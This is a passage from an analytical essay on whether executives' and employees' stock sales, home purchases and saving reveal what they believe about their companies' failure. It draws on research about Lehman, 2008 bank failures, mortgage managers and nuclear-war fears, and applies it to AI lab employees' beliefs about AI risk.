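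Several commentators took this loss as proof that Fuld hadn't seen the danger. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) traces the argument to writers including Floyd Norris of the *New York Times*, who concluded that Wall Street's pay had not caused the financial crisis, and Jeffrey Friedman in the *Wall Street Journal*. On this view, bankers who lost so much of their own money must have taken their risks by mistake. Bonuses and stock awards could not have tempted them to gamble with the bank, because their own wealth was at stake too.

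People who argue from AI lab employees' holdings reason the same way. The $931 million overstates how much Fuld chose to keep, because it includes stock he couldn't yet sell. He may have been free to sell only 4.6 million shares, worth about $395 million at the peak. That would still be an enormous sum to leave in a bank he thought was about to fail.

Fuld also had not recently put much of his own cash into the stock. Bebchuk and colleagues found that he made all his reported open-market purchases between 1994 and 1996. His large holding in 2008 came mostly from stock he had received as pay over the years.

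### What the bankers had already taken out

Norris also wrote that most of Fuld's pay was in stock and options he "never cashed in". Bebchuk and colleagues checked this against the executives' trading reports to the SEC. They added up the sales of the top five executives at Lehman and the top five at Bear Stearns, another investment bank, which collapsed six months before Lehman and was sold to JPMorgan. They subtracted what the executives paid to buy shares and exercise options, and treated missing years as zero. Amounts below are in January 2009 dollars.

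| Top five executives | Lehman Brothers | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash from equity sales, 2000–2008 | $850 million | $1,106 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $164 million | $327 million |
| Value of other stock left after the collapse | $0 | $29 million |
| Total | $1,014 million | $1,462 million |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | $601 million | $798 million |
| Total minus starting value | $413 million | $664 million |
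| Shares sold, 2000–2007 | 23.5 million | 8.1 million |
| Shares held in 2008 | 18.8 million | 6.8 million |

The two rows for share counts leave out one executive at each bank, who had left by 2008. The other executives had sold more shares before the collapse than they still owned when it happened.

Fuld alone received $461 million from equity sales and $62 million in bonuses. He started 2000 with stock and options worth about $301 million, so he came out roughly $222 million ahead even though his remaining shares were worth nothing. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, sold 2.7 million shares, kept 5.7 million, and finished only about $28 million ahead.

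These gains don't mean that the stock was a good investment. Most of the money was pay for eight years of work, and the executives could have invested their original holdings elsewhere in 2000. But the gains do show that the collapse didn't wipe these people out. Looking only at what someone still holds is misleading. An observer who counted only the 10.9 million shares Fuld had in 2008 would have missed the 12.4 million he had already sold.

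### What they foresaw and what they risked

Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that the executives did not foresee an imminent collapse, because they would otherwise have sold all the shares they could in 2007. The yearly totals support this. Lehman's top five executives took out about $170 million in 2005, $167 million in 2006 and $116 million in 2007. At Bear Stearns, sales peaked at $318 million in 2003 and fell to $48 million in 2007. Executives who expected disaster would probably have sold more while the price was high, although the law barred them from trading on specific inside information.

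They also concluded that the executives could still profit from taking excessive risks. Neither bank could take back bonuses it had paid for profits that later vanished. Stock awards could usually be sold after five years, so long-serving executives had a new batch to sell every year. They gained from anything that raised that year's share price, even if it also made later ruin more likely. James Kwak, writing on the blog The Baseline Scenario, compared them to someone who buys and sells houses with borrowed money in a rising market and sets aside some cash after each sale. When the market finally crashes, that person loses the last few houses but keeps the cash.

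The two conclusions are compatible because the first is about an imminent collapse and the second about a possible one. Suppose an executive thinks that each year her bank has a 10% chance of failing and its shares will otherwise rise by 25%. On average, $100 of stock becomes $112.50 after a year, so she may well keep most of her shares. But the bank would also have a 41% chance of failing within five years. Her unsold shares would be good evidence that she doesn't expect the bank to fail next month, but very poor evidence that she thinks it is safe.

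Lehman's leaders knew they were taking more risk. In *Paid to Fail*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann noted that a court-appointed bankruptcy examiner described how the leaders deliberately chose a more aggressive strategy and borrowed much more to pursue it. The leaders may have underestimated the danger, or accepted it because the rewards came before the losses. Bebchuk and colleagues did not claim to know which. They established that the executives had an incentive to gamble, but not that it changed any decision. An executive who saw no danger would have behaved the same way without that incentive.

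Fuld had already sold a fortune in Lehman stock and kept another, and he was wrong about how close the bank was to failing. Each of Anthropic's founders also sold a fortune in stock at the listing and kept much more. Their remaining shares suggest they don't expect the company to be worthless within months, but are poor evidence of how safe they think it is over several years.

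## Insider selling before corporate failures in large samples

Enron and Lehman Brothers were extreme cases, so their executives' trades may not be typical. Economists have also compared trades at hundreds of less famous failed companies with trades at companies that survived. Several of these studies found that executives sold more before a failure, but some found no difference. In the best-documented cases, the executives still owned a great deal of stock when their companies failed.

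### How researchers detect informed trades

US law requires a listed company's directors, its executives and anyone who owns more than 10% of its stock to report their trades in that stock, usually to the SEC. Since 2002, the deadline has been two business days. The report, called Form 4, gives the date, price and number of shares, and distinguishes open-market trades from events such as stock grants. Ordinary employees don't file, so most of this research covers only directors, executives and large shareholders.

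Researchers can't observe what an executive knew, so they look at how the share price moved after she traded. They calculate an abnormal return, which is the stock's return minus that of similar stocks over the same period. If a stock falls 5% in the six months after a sale while similar stocks gain 3%, its abnormal return is −8%. One result could easily be luck, but negative abnormal returns after thousands of sales would suggest that the sellers knew something.

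Researchers also need to compare executives' sales before a failure with sales by executives at similar companies that didn't fail, or by the same executives in ordinary years. *Another CEO scandal?*, an article in Maclean's, reported that executives at the 14 largest US financial institutions were 30 times more likely to sell their stock than to buy it between 2000 and 2008, and presented this as a sign that they had seen the 2008 crisis coming. Without either comparison, the figure means little, because people who receive stock as pay seldom need to buy more, and the 14 institutions included Goldman Sachs, which survived.

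Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski made the second kind of comparison in *Decoding Inside Information* (2012). They classed insiders as routine traders if they had traded in the same calendar month for three years in a row, and treated the others' trades as opportunistic. Someone who sells every March after her bonus arrives is probably not reacting to news. Copying the opportunistic trades would have earned an investor an abnormal return of about 0.8% a month, and copying the routine ones almost none.

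Purchases usually reveal more than sales. An executive who spends her own cash on a stock that already dominates her wealth probably expects it to rise, whereas she might sell to buy a house, pay tax or diversify. Suppose 30 of every 100 executives sell in an ordinary year and 2 buy. If private bad news raises the number of sellers to 36, the likelihood ratio for a sale is only 1.2. If private good news raises the number of buyers to 6, the ratio for a purchase is 3, although fewer people changed their behaviour. An executive who sells just before bad news also risks prosecution and shareholder lawsuits, which may deter the sales that would reveal the most.

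### Bankruptcies

Seyhun and Bradley (1997), in *Corporate Bankruptcy and Insider Trading*, studied 525 firms that filed for bankruptcy between 1963 and 1992. They found significant insider selling before the filings, especially by top executives. In general, insiders sold before prices fell and bought afterward.

The Los Angeles Times article *Inside Trades May Be Investment Weather Vane* gives figures from what appears to be an earlier version of the study, which covered 335 companies. Some of the selling began as much as five years before the filing. In the final two years before it, top executives sold almost seven shares for every one they bought, while ordinary shareholders lost an average of 75%.

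Loderer and Sheehan (1989), in *Corporate Bankruptcy and Managers' Self‐Serving Behavior*, compared bankrupt firms with similar firms that survived. The bankrupt firms' stock lost over 90% of its value in the five years before bankruptcy, but there was little evidence that their insiders owned less stock or had cut their holdings more than insiders at the surviving firms. Loderer and Sheehan concluded that insiders' holdings and trades appeared to provide no information about a firm's value.

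Gosnell (1992), in *Bankruptcy and Insider Trading*, found that insiders at firms that went bankrupt traded more in the two years beforehand than insiders at surviving firms of the same size and industry, but only if the firm's shares traded over the counter, through dealers and not on an exchange. These tended to be smaller companies with fewer analysts following them, so their insiders may have known more that the price didn't yet reflect. If so, a heavily scrutinised company such as Anthropic is more like the exchange-listed firms, where the study found no such difference.

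A company can also close without going bankrupt. In a voluntary liquidation, it sells its assets, pays its debts and gives shareholders what is left, which may be more than the shares were trading for. Eyssell's *Corporate Insiders and the Death of the Firm* found heavy insider selling before bankruptcies but heavy net buying before voluntary liquidations. In both cases the company was about to disappear, but the insiders' trades depended on what shareholders would receive.

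### Whether bankers saw the 2008 crisis coming

The financial crisis let researchers compare many failing banks at once. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined whether the chief executives of 98 US banks had sold off their shares before or during the crisis, and found that most had not. In 2007 and 2008 the chief executives sold about 2% of their holdings in a typical quarter, and new stock grants roughly replaced what they sold. More than three-quarters reported no sales at all.

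The average chief executive held shares worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006 and lost $31.5 million over the next two years, more than 90% of it on shares he hadn't sold. A few very large losses raise that average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched the trading reports for contracts that would have protected the executives against a falling share price and found none.

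One study found that banks did worse in the financial crisis if their chief executives had more money at stake in the bank's stock. When this exposure was one standard deviation higher, the bank's return was 9.6 percentage points lower. This doesn't prove that owning stock led to bad decisions, but anyone who took a chief executive's large holding as a sign that the bank was safe would have tended to pick banks that did worse.

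*Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (Peydró, Akin and Marin, 2016) seems to contradict this. It measured how much stock the top five executives at each of 170 banks sold between January 2005 and March 2006, just before US house prices peaked. Banks where those sales had increased by one standard deviation more had returns 7.33 percentage points lower during the crisis. Among banks with above-average exposure to property, the difference was 13.33 points. Sales by independent directors and less senior officers did not predict returns, as one would expect if only the top executives understood the risks.

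The effect is real but modest. Returns varied so much between banks (the standard deviation was 35 percentage points) that a simple correlation of this size would explain only about 4% of the variation.

Peydró and colleagues argue that their results are consistent with those of Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who looked only at trades from 2007 onwards. By then, an executive who knew about specific losses would have broken the law by selling. On this theory, informed executives sell early, while their worries are still general, and stop as the evidence becomes concrete. Consistent with this, sales between July 2006 and June 2007 didn't predict how badly a bank would do. An executive who doesn't sell in the months before a collapse may therefore know a great deal about it.

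Peter Cziraki reached a different conclusion about the timing in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (2018). He found no difference before 2006 between insiders at banks with high and low exposure to housing. From mid-2006, when house prices first fell, insiders at the more exposed banks were 20% more likely to sell. Peydró and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger sample, their focus on the top five executives and their different statistical method.

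The timing of the sales affects what they imply about the executives' beliefs. If executives at the riskiest banks sold unusually heavily in 2005, they probably understood the danger while they were still taking the risks. If they started only in mid-2006, they were responding to the same house-price figures as everyone else, but with a better idea of what those figures meant for their own bank. Neither study settles this, but both suggest that, well before the crisis, some bankers knew more than the market.

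The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest because they address different questions. Peydró and colleagues and Cziraki test whether executives at the worst-hit banks sold more than others, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz test whether chief executives got out of their stock. An early version of Cziraki's work shows how the answers can differ. *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis* (2011) found that chief executives of the most exposed banks sold 9 percentage points more of their holdings in 2006 than in other years, tripling their usual rate and implying an increase from about 4.5% to 13.5%. At that rate, a chief executive with $60 million in stock would have sold about $8 million and kept $52 million. His sales would stand out in a statistical comparison, but he would still lose most of his fortune if the bank failed.

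Bolton and Sanjai Bhagat dispute the view that the risks were unforeseen in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*. Using data on pay and stock sales at the 14 large institutions between 2000 and 2008, they side with Bebchuk and colleagues. But, as at Lehman, eight years of stock sales are better evidence of an incentive to take risks than of foresight.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the other failures of 2023

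Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, sold 12,451 shares for $3.6 million eleven days before the bank failed on 10 March 2023. *Silicon Valley Bank’s CEO sold $3.6 million of stock* (Weinstein, 2023) reported that it was his first sale in more than a year. It looked like a clear case of an insider selling because he expected the failure.

The filing makes the sale look less dramatic. The Journalist's Resource explains that Becker bought the shares that day by exercising options, for $1.3 million, and sold them immediately, so he owned as many shares afterwards as he had that morning. He had also arranged the sale on 26 January under a preset trading plan. But Senator Sherrod Brown (2023) pointed out to the SEC that Becker and the bank's finance chief had both adopted their plans only in late January, so the plans are weak evidence that they weren't already worried. Under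 the 90-day wait that US rules now impose on executives, Becker couldn't have sold until late April, after the bank had failed.

Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed that spring. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that 15 top executives at the three banks disposed of $214 million in stock between January 2021 and March 2023, including $129 million by the chief executives. None of the 15 bought any stock on the open market in that period.

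| Executive | Stock disposed of, January 2021 to March 2023 | Shares still held at failure, at end-2022 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, chief executive | $30.7 million | $22.8 million |
| Signature, chief executive | $39.8 million | $23.8 million |
| First Republic, chief executive from March 2022 | $5.3 million | $7.1 million |
| First Republic, founder and previous chief executive | $53.0 million | $85.2 million |

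These four people still held shares that had been worth $139 million about ten weeks before the first bank failed. Becker's much-criticised February sale was about an eighth of what he had disposed of since 2021. According to Axios' *Chart* (2023), his stake had been worth nearly $60 million in late 2021, and he kept enough of it to lose a large sum. Signature's chief executive last disposed of stock on 22 March 2022, almost a year before the bank failed.

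We can't tell whether any of these sales were unusual without knowing what executives at healthy banks sold over the same period. Some of the sales at First Republic may have been routine. A spokesman for the bank's founder told Fox Business that the founder's sales in early 2023 were consistent with his annual estate planning and charitable giving (*First Republic Bank executives sold $12 million in stock*). If he had sold in the same months in each of the previous three years, Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski's method would have classed him as a routine trader, even though his bank was about to fail.

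Investors could easily have missed these sales. Fox Business' *Signature Bank insiders sold $100M in stock during crypto surge* reports that Signature and First Republic were the only S&P 500 companies that filed insider trades with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation instead of the SEC. Few investors looked there, and services that track insider trades usually missed the filings.

Executives at other regional banks also held their stock and lost $267 million within days of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank Executives Lost $267 Million in SVB-Spurred Stock Swoon* (2023). Bhagat and Laurion (2024), in *Silicon Valley Bank Demise*, propose requiring senior bankers to keep their stock until six to twelve months after they leave office. That might discourage reckless lending, but because the bankers couldn't sell, their holdings would no longer be evidence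 of what they believe.

### What ordinary employees' decisions predict

Ordinary employees don't file trading reports, but a few researchers have obtained company records of their decisions. In *Information Distribution within Firms* (2003), Steven Huddart and Mark Lang studied option exercises by tens of thousands of employees at seven companies. An employee who exercises an option early usually sells the shares at once and gives up any later gain, so someone who expects the price to rise has a reason to wait. Huddart and Lang found that a company's stock did worse after months when many employees exercised than after months when few did. Both junior and senior employees' decisions were informative.

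Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen found something similar for purchases in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (2016). They studied employee stock purchase plans, in which staff buy company shares through payroll deductions, often at a 15% discount. An employee who pays $85 for a $100 share and sells it immediately makes almost 18%, so joining a plan doesn't require faith in the company. But companies whose employees bought more stock tended to do better over the following year.

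These results are possible even if each employee knows very little. Suppose that 10% of a company's staff exercise options in an ordinary month, and 13% do so when the company is heading for trouble. One employee's exercise is then weak evidence of trouble, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. But among 1,000 employees, the expected number who exercise rises from 100 to 130, while chance alone would usually move it by only 10 or so, so the total would be good evidence of trouble.

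Pooling works only if employees' other reasons for acting are unrelated to one another. If the share price jumps and everyone exercises their options at once, the total rises even if no one has inside information. In *Psychological Factors and Stock Option Exercise* (1999), Heath, Huddart and Lang showed that exercises roughly doubled when the share price passed its high for the previous year.

A shared habit of chasing past gains probably helps explain why the retirement contributions that Huberman and Sengmueller studied didn't predict returns. Adding up thousands of employees' contributions doesn't remove this mistake, and the totals mainly reflected old decisions. Exercising an option requires a new decision about money the employee can have now, which gives her more reason to use what she knows.

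### Why unusual selling is a weak alarm

According to an article from Imperial College London, the findings of Peydró and colleagues alone wouldn't fully justify banning bank insiders from trading. Regulators could instead treat heavy selling by top executives as an early warning of trouble, though most companies whose executives sell heavily don't fail.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 companies will fail within two years, and that executives sell unusually heavily at 60% of the companies that will fail and 20% of those that won't. The alarm then sounds at 6 failing companies and 198 healthy ones. Only 6 of the 204 companies, or about 3%, actually fail. Heavy selling has tripled the odds of failure, but failure is still very unlikely. The result depends on how common failure was to begin with:

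| Chance of failure beforehand | After unusual selling | After no unusual selling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 11.1% |

Even a far better warning signal, one that flagged 90% of failing companies and 5% of healthy ones, would be wrong in about 85% of the cases it flagged if 1% of companies failed.

Real selling patterns may be less distinctive than the invented ones. At 120 (71%) of the 170 banks that Peydró and colleagues studied, top executives sold more in the period before the house-price peak than in the preceding year, partly because the later period was three months longer. Regulators who treated any increase as a warning would have flagged all 120. They could set a higher threshold, but they would then miss more of the banks that were in trouble.

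### Trading reports and the AI labs

All these studies test whether insiders' trades predict a company's share price or its survival over months or a few years. None tests whether the trades predict harm to other people, which a company can cause while its shares do well. Cigarette makers' shares were excellent investments for decades while cigarettes killed millions of people, so an executive who knew how deadly the product was had no financial reason to sell. If an AI company's models were dangerous but profitable, its executives might likewise have no financial reason to sell.

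The research is more relevant to whether insiders expect a lab's share price to collapse soon, but there is almost no data on this yet. OpenAI isn't listed, so its executives don't file trading reports. Alphabet's top executives do, but their trades reflect the prospects of the whole company, and most Google DeepMind researchers don't file any reports. Anthropic's executives and directors have been filing only since its listing in November 2026, and the lock-up has restricted their sales throughout.

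Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski's method needs three years of trades to tell routine sellers from opportunistic ones, so nobody could apply it to Anthropic's executives before 2029. Before then, the company itself can count how many employees sold the 10% of their shares that they were free to sell at the listing, and see whether the number rises or falls at later releases. Those totals might help to predict the share price, as employees' option exercises did at the seven companies Huddart and Lang studied, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

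## Insiders' homes, savings and debts as evidence of belief

An AI lab decides how much equity its employees receive and, until it goes public, when they can sell it. Because employees decide for themselves whether to buy a second home, how much to borrow and how much to save for old age, these choices can be better evidence of belief than company stock. This is true only if the event they fear would make the choice a bad one.

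### Mortgage managers and their own homes

The best study of this kind, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014), checked whether people who traded home loans on Wall Street had protected themselves from the US housing crash when they bought and sold their own homes. In the early 2000s, Wall Street firms bought home loans, pooled them and sold investors the right to the repayments, a business called securitisation. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that those who traded the loans had seen the crash coming.

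The researchers preferred homes to company stock as evidence of belief because loyalty to an employer can distort what people do with its shares, as Cohen's work on retirement plans suggests. A home is also a large part of most households' wealth, so even a well-paid banker has a strong reason to think carefully about its price.

Cheng and colleagues took their sample from the public list of about 1,760 people registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They wanted mid-level managers, such as vice-presidents and traders, whose job was to understand what the securities were worth. They drew 613 names and kept 400, after dropping people who worked on other kinds of loan, lived abroad or had names too common to trace. They explain in an online appendix that they used Google and LinkedIn to work out each person's age and location, then searched a database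 of deeds, property tax assessments and mortgages.

The researchers compared the managers with 400 equity analysts and 400 lawyers. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, but they studied companies other than homebuilders. The lawyers didn't specialise in property, and the researchers matched them to the managers by age and location. The records covered 2000 to 2010 and also showed who had bought nothing, so the researchers could measure caution as well as activity.

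### What the managers bought and sold

People who foresaw the crash might have sold homes before it, avoided buying more, earned better returns on property than other people, or bought homes that were cheap for their income. Cheng and colleagues tested all four possibilities.

| Measure | Managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
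| Second homes bought and moves to more expensive homes in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return from trading homes, 2000–2010, relative to keeping the original ones | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Average home price divided by income, 2000–2003 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Average home price divided by income, 2004–2006 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The managers showed no sign of selling their homes early. Between 2004 and 2006 they sold at about the same rate as the analysts, once the researchers adjusted for age and for owning several homes. They sold somewhat more than the analysts from 2007 to 2009, but the difference came mostly from managers who had lost their jobs.

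The managers weren't cautious about buying either. In 2005, after the same adjustments, they made 6.8 more purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The gap with the lawyers was 3.7, which could be due to chance. Only 336 of the managers owned a home at any time in the period, so the 2005 figure reflects about 40 purchases at most and is imprecise. Still, the managers bought more than the other groups in each of the three boom years, whereas cautious managers would have bought less.

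The pattern was stronger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much more than in New York. In 2004 and 2005, managers there made about 22 more of these purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts did, compared with 5 or 6 more in New York. The Californian comparison includes only 52 people, but managers who understood the bubble should have been most careful where it was largest.

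The researchers compared each person's trades with a plan of keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. All three groups would have done better by not trading. The managers' trading cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did, after adjusting for age. Managers at firms that issued the securities did 6 points worse than those at firms that invested in them, and managers at firms whose shares collapsed did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms that fared best. If managers at the issuing firms had knowingly sold securities they expected to fail, they should have done better with their own homes than the managers at the firms that bought them.

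The test of conservative consumption is the weakest of the four. Among managers who bought homes, average income rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. Managers who expected a crash should have seen that the extra income might not last and bought homes that were cheaper relative to their income. They don't seem to have done so, but the boom-period figure covers only 73 managers, and mortgage applications probably understate bankers' pay. The estimate is so imprecise that the managers could have cut their spending on homes by about 0.7 times a year's income relative to the analysts. Later sales are more informative. In 2007 and 2008 the managers sold the homes they had bought during the boom much more often than the other groups did, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to continue.

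The researchers also looked at debt. A manager who expected a crash might have bought a house almost entirely with borrowed money, planning to leave the lender with the loss. But the median buyer in every group borrowed close to 80% of the price throughout the period. The managers also didn't favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue a borrower's other assets.

### Sincere mistakes by well-informed people

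Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see the managers' whole finances. Some managers might have bet against homebuilders' shares while buying houses, although betting against house prices was difficult. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records, who took out many of the worst loans). They may have thought poorly of those loans and still believed that house prices in general would hold up. This distinction matters because emails from later lawsuits show some people in the business calling the securities garbage. Averages could also hide a few managers who foresaw the crash.

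Even so, the study is good evidence that the typical manager sincerely thought housing was a safe investment. Enron's leaders had deceived Tom Padgett into a similar mistake about their company, whereas the mortgage managers valued these loans for a living and had better information than almost anyone. Their mistake fits the finding by Peydró and colleagues that only top executives' stock sales predicted how badly a bank would do.

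AI researchers could be just as wrong when they feel safe as when they feel afraid, because expertise in how a model works doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

Researchers couldn't simply repeat the home-buying test with AI lab employees. Falling house prices made buying a home in 2005 a bad decision, but extinction wouldn't make buying one now a bad decision, because the owner would have somewhere to live in the meantime. An Anthropic engineer who buys an expensive house in San Francisco is partly betting that rich AI companies will keep local prices high. Her purchase suggests that she expects the boom to last a few years, but it is almost no evidence of what she expects after that.

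A large mortgage might appeal to someone who fears extinction. A borrower with a 30-year loan of $1 million at 6% has repaid only about $163,000 of the loan after ten years. If the world ended then, she would have had ten years' use of the house and would never repay the rest. She would still have paid interest, so the loan makes sense only if she values what it lets her buy now. Fear of extinction should therefore mainly affect how she divides her money between the present and the future.

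### Why a chance of extinction should reduce saving

An employee who fears extinction has the same reason to save less as she has to sell some shares and spend the money, because she may not be alive to use what she keeps. Let r be the interest rate after inflation, and ρ the return she would want for waiting a year if she were certain to survive. Let d be the chance that everyone dies during the year. Her savings grow by a factor of 1 + r, but she benefits only if she is alive, which has a probability of 1 − d. If she expects to be equally well off in both years, saving is worthwhile only if

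(1 − d) × (1 + r) is at least 1 + ρ.

With ρ at 1% and no risk of extinction, she needs a return of 1%. If d is 2%, she needs 3.1%, and if it is 10%, she needs 12.2%. For small risks the required return is roughly ρ + d, so d works like the extra impatience in Merton's model.

A risk of human extinction should reduce a person's saving more than an equal risk of only their own death. A parent with a fatal illness may keep saving for her children, but she loses that reason to save if the children would die too.

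People seem to plan less for the future when they expect to die sooner. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several studies of this. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Education differs from saving, but both involve giving something up now for a benefit years later.

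### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent for a whole population worrying about its survival. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the share who said this had fallen to 29%.

The economist Joel Slemrod proposed that fear of nuclear war had lowered American saving. He reasoned that people who expect a shorter future are less willing to put off spending. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of US saving since the Second World War.

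*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, also by Slemrod, compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Private saving was lower where more people thought a world war was likely. A 10% increase in the fraction who thought so was associated with a 4.1 percentage point drop in the saving rate.

That effect is almost too large to believe. If it means that 10 more people in every 100 expected war, and only those 10 changed their behaviour, each would have had to cut their saving by 41% of their income. Other differences between the countries probably explain some of the difference in saving, and 20 countries are too few to separate all of these from fear of war.

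Surveys of individuals avoid part of this problem. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, but something they didn't measure could still explain it. For example, a person who has just had a bad year may save less and feel gloomier about world affairs.

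Evidence over a longer period points the same way. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings*, found that expectations of war significantly lowered saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993, though not all of it. (The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues describes the American findings the wrong way round, as more fear going with more saving.)

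These studies support the idea that ordinary people respond to a shared danger by saving less. They don't show how strongly people respond to extinction itself, because the prospect of surviving a nuclear war but losing one's bank and investments also discourages saving in ordinary accounts.

### What interest rates say about investors' fears

If most savers expected a catastrophe, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that interest rates should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world. A single engineer who expects a catastrophe can't affect those rates.

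Their argument starts from a standard formula that economists call the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is approximately

r = ρ + d + g ÷ σ,

where g is the expected growth of people's spending and σ is their willingness to spend more in some years than in others. Growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

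Moderate fear of extinction has a much smaller effect. A 10% chance within a decade, slightly less than Evan Hubinger's estimate, is about 1% a year. If every investor believed it, the interest rate in this example would rise only from 2% to about 3%. Ordinary economic news could easily hide a change of that size, especially a gradual one.

In a January 2023 essay that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates are better evidence against expectations of explosive growth than against a modest fear of extinction. High rates would be ambiguous too, since the formula predicts them both when investors expect to be rich and when they expect to die.

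The link with growth appears in past data, but it is weak. When professional forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one percentage point, its real interest rate rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in interest rates.

Several economists have questioned the growth part of the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection, which they take from the economist Philip Trammell. If AI creates wonderful new things to buy, people may still value extra money highly once they are rich, and so keep saving. This exception doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the new goods.

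In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which AI can do most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca had already argued in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that people have a strong incentive to save more before advanced AI arrives if their wealth at that point determines how much of its labour they control.

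Bond yields have fallen around releases of new AI models. In the latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found average declines of more than 0.1 percentage points in some US government bond yields, lasting about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, yields didn't change by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper, limited to 2023 and 2024, also found declines.

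In the simple theory, yields should have risen if these releases had made investors more afraid of extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average decline in yields corresponds to either slightly lower expected growth or a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Thirty lasting falls of that size would total almost 3 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least about 3%, which is hard to believe of the bond market in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-protected bonds, which a change in the chance of extinction alone can't explain.

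Other explanations don't involve fear. AI may enrich people who save a lot, or improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. The average effect may also be weaker than it looks. After Andrews and Farboodi corrected for testing many bonds at once, the overall result was statistically significant for the 15 trading days on either side of a release but not for the 30 on either side. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone could download, which is a further puzzle.

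Bond yields mostly reflect what large investors believe, and AI lab employees are a tiny fraction of investors. So even a perfect interpretation of yields would not show whether a researcher at OpenAI is saving for old age.

### AI researchers who don't save for retirement

The evidence on AI researchers' own saving is anecdotal. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a 401(k) because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason in the same article, but he also expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money.

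Both men lead organisations that campaign about the danger, so they aren't typical of people who build AI. Journalists also have little reason to quote researchers who pay into their pensions as usual. The two cases show that some worried people claim to act on their beliefs, but not how common this is at the labs.

Someone who fears a catastrophe may still do better by using a retirement account. Suppose an employer adds $50 to every $100 an employee contributes, and she pays 35% tax. If she takes the $100 as salary, she keeps $65. If she contributes it, leaves the job a year later with the full match and withdraws everything, she pays income tax and a 10% penalty on $150 and keeps $82.50. Even someone who expects the world to last only five more years would usually gain by taking the employer's money, so refusing it would be mostly symbolic.

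For lab employees, a small pension may also be weak evidence of what they believe. A researcher with $10 million in vested shares who puts nothing into her 401(k) is still saving a lot unless she sells the shares and spends the proceeds.

### How to study lab employees' saving

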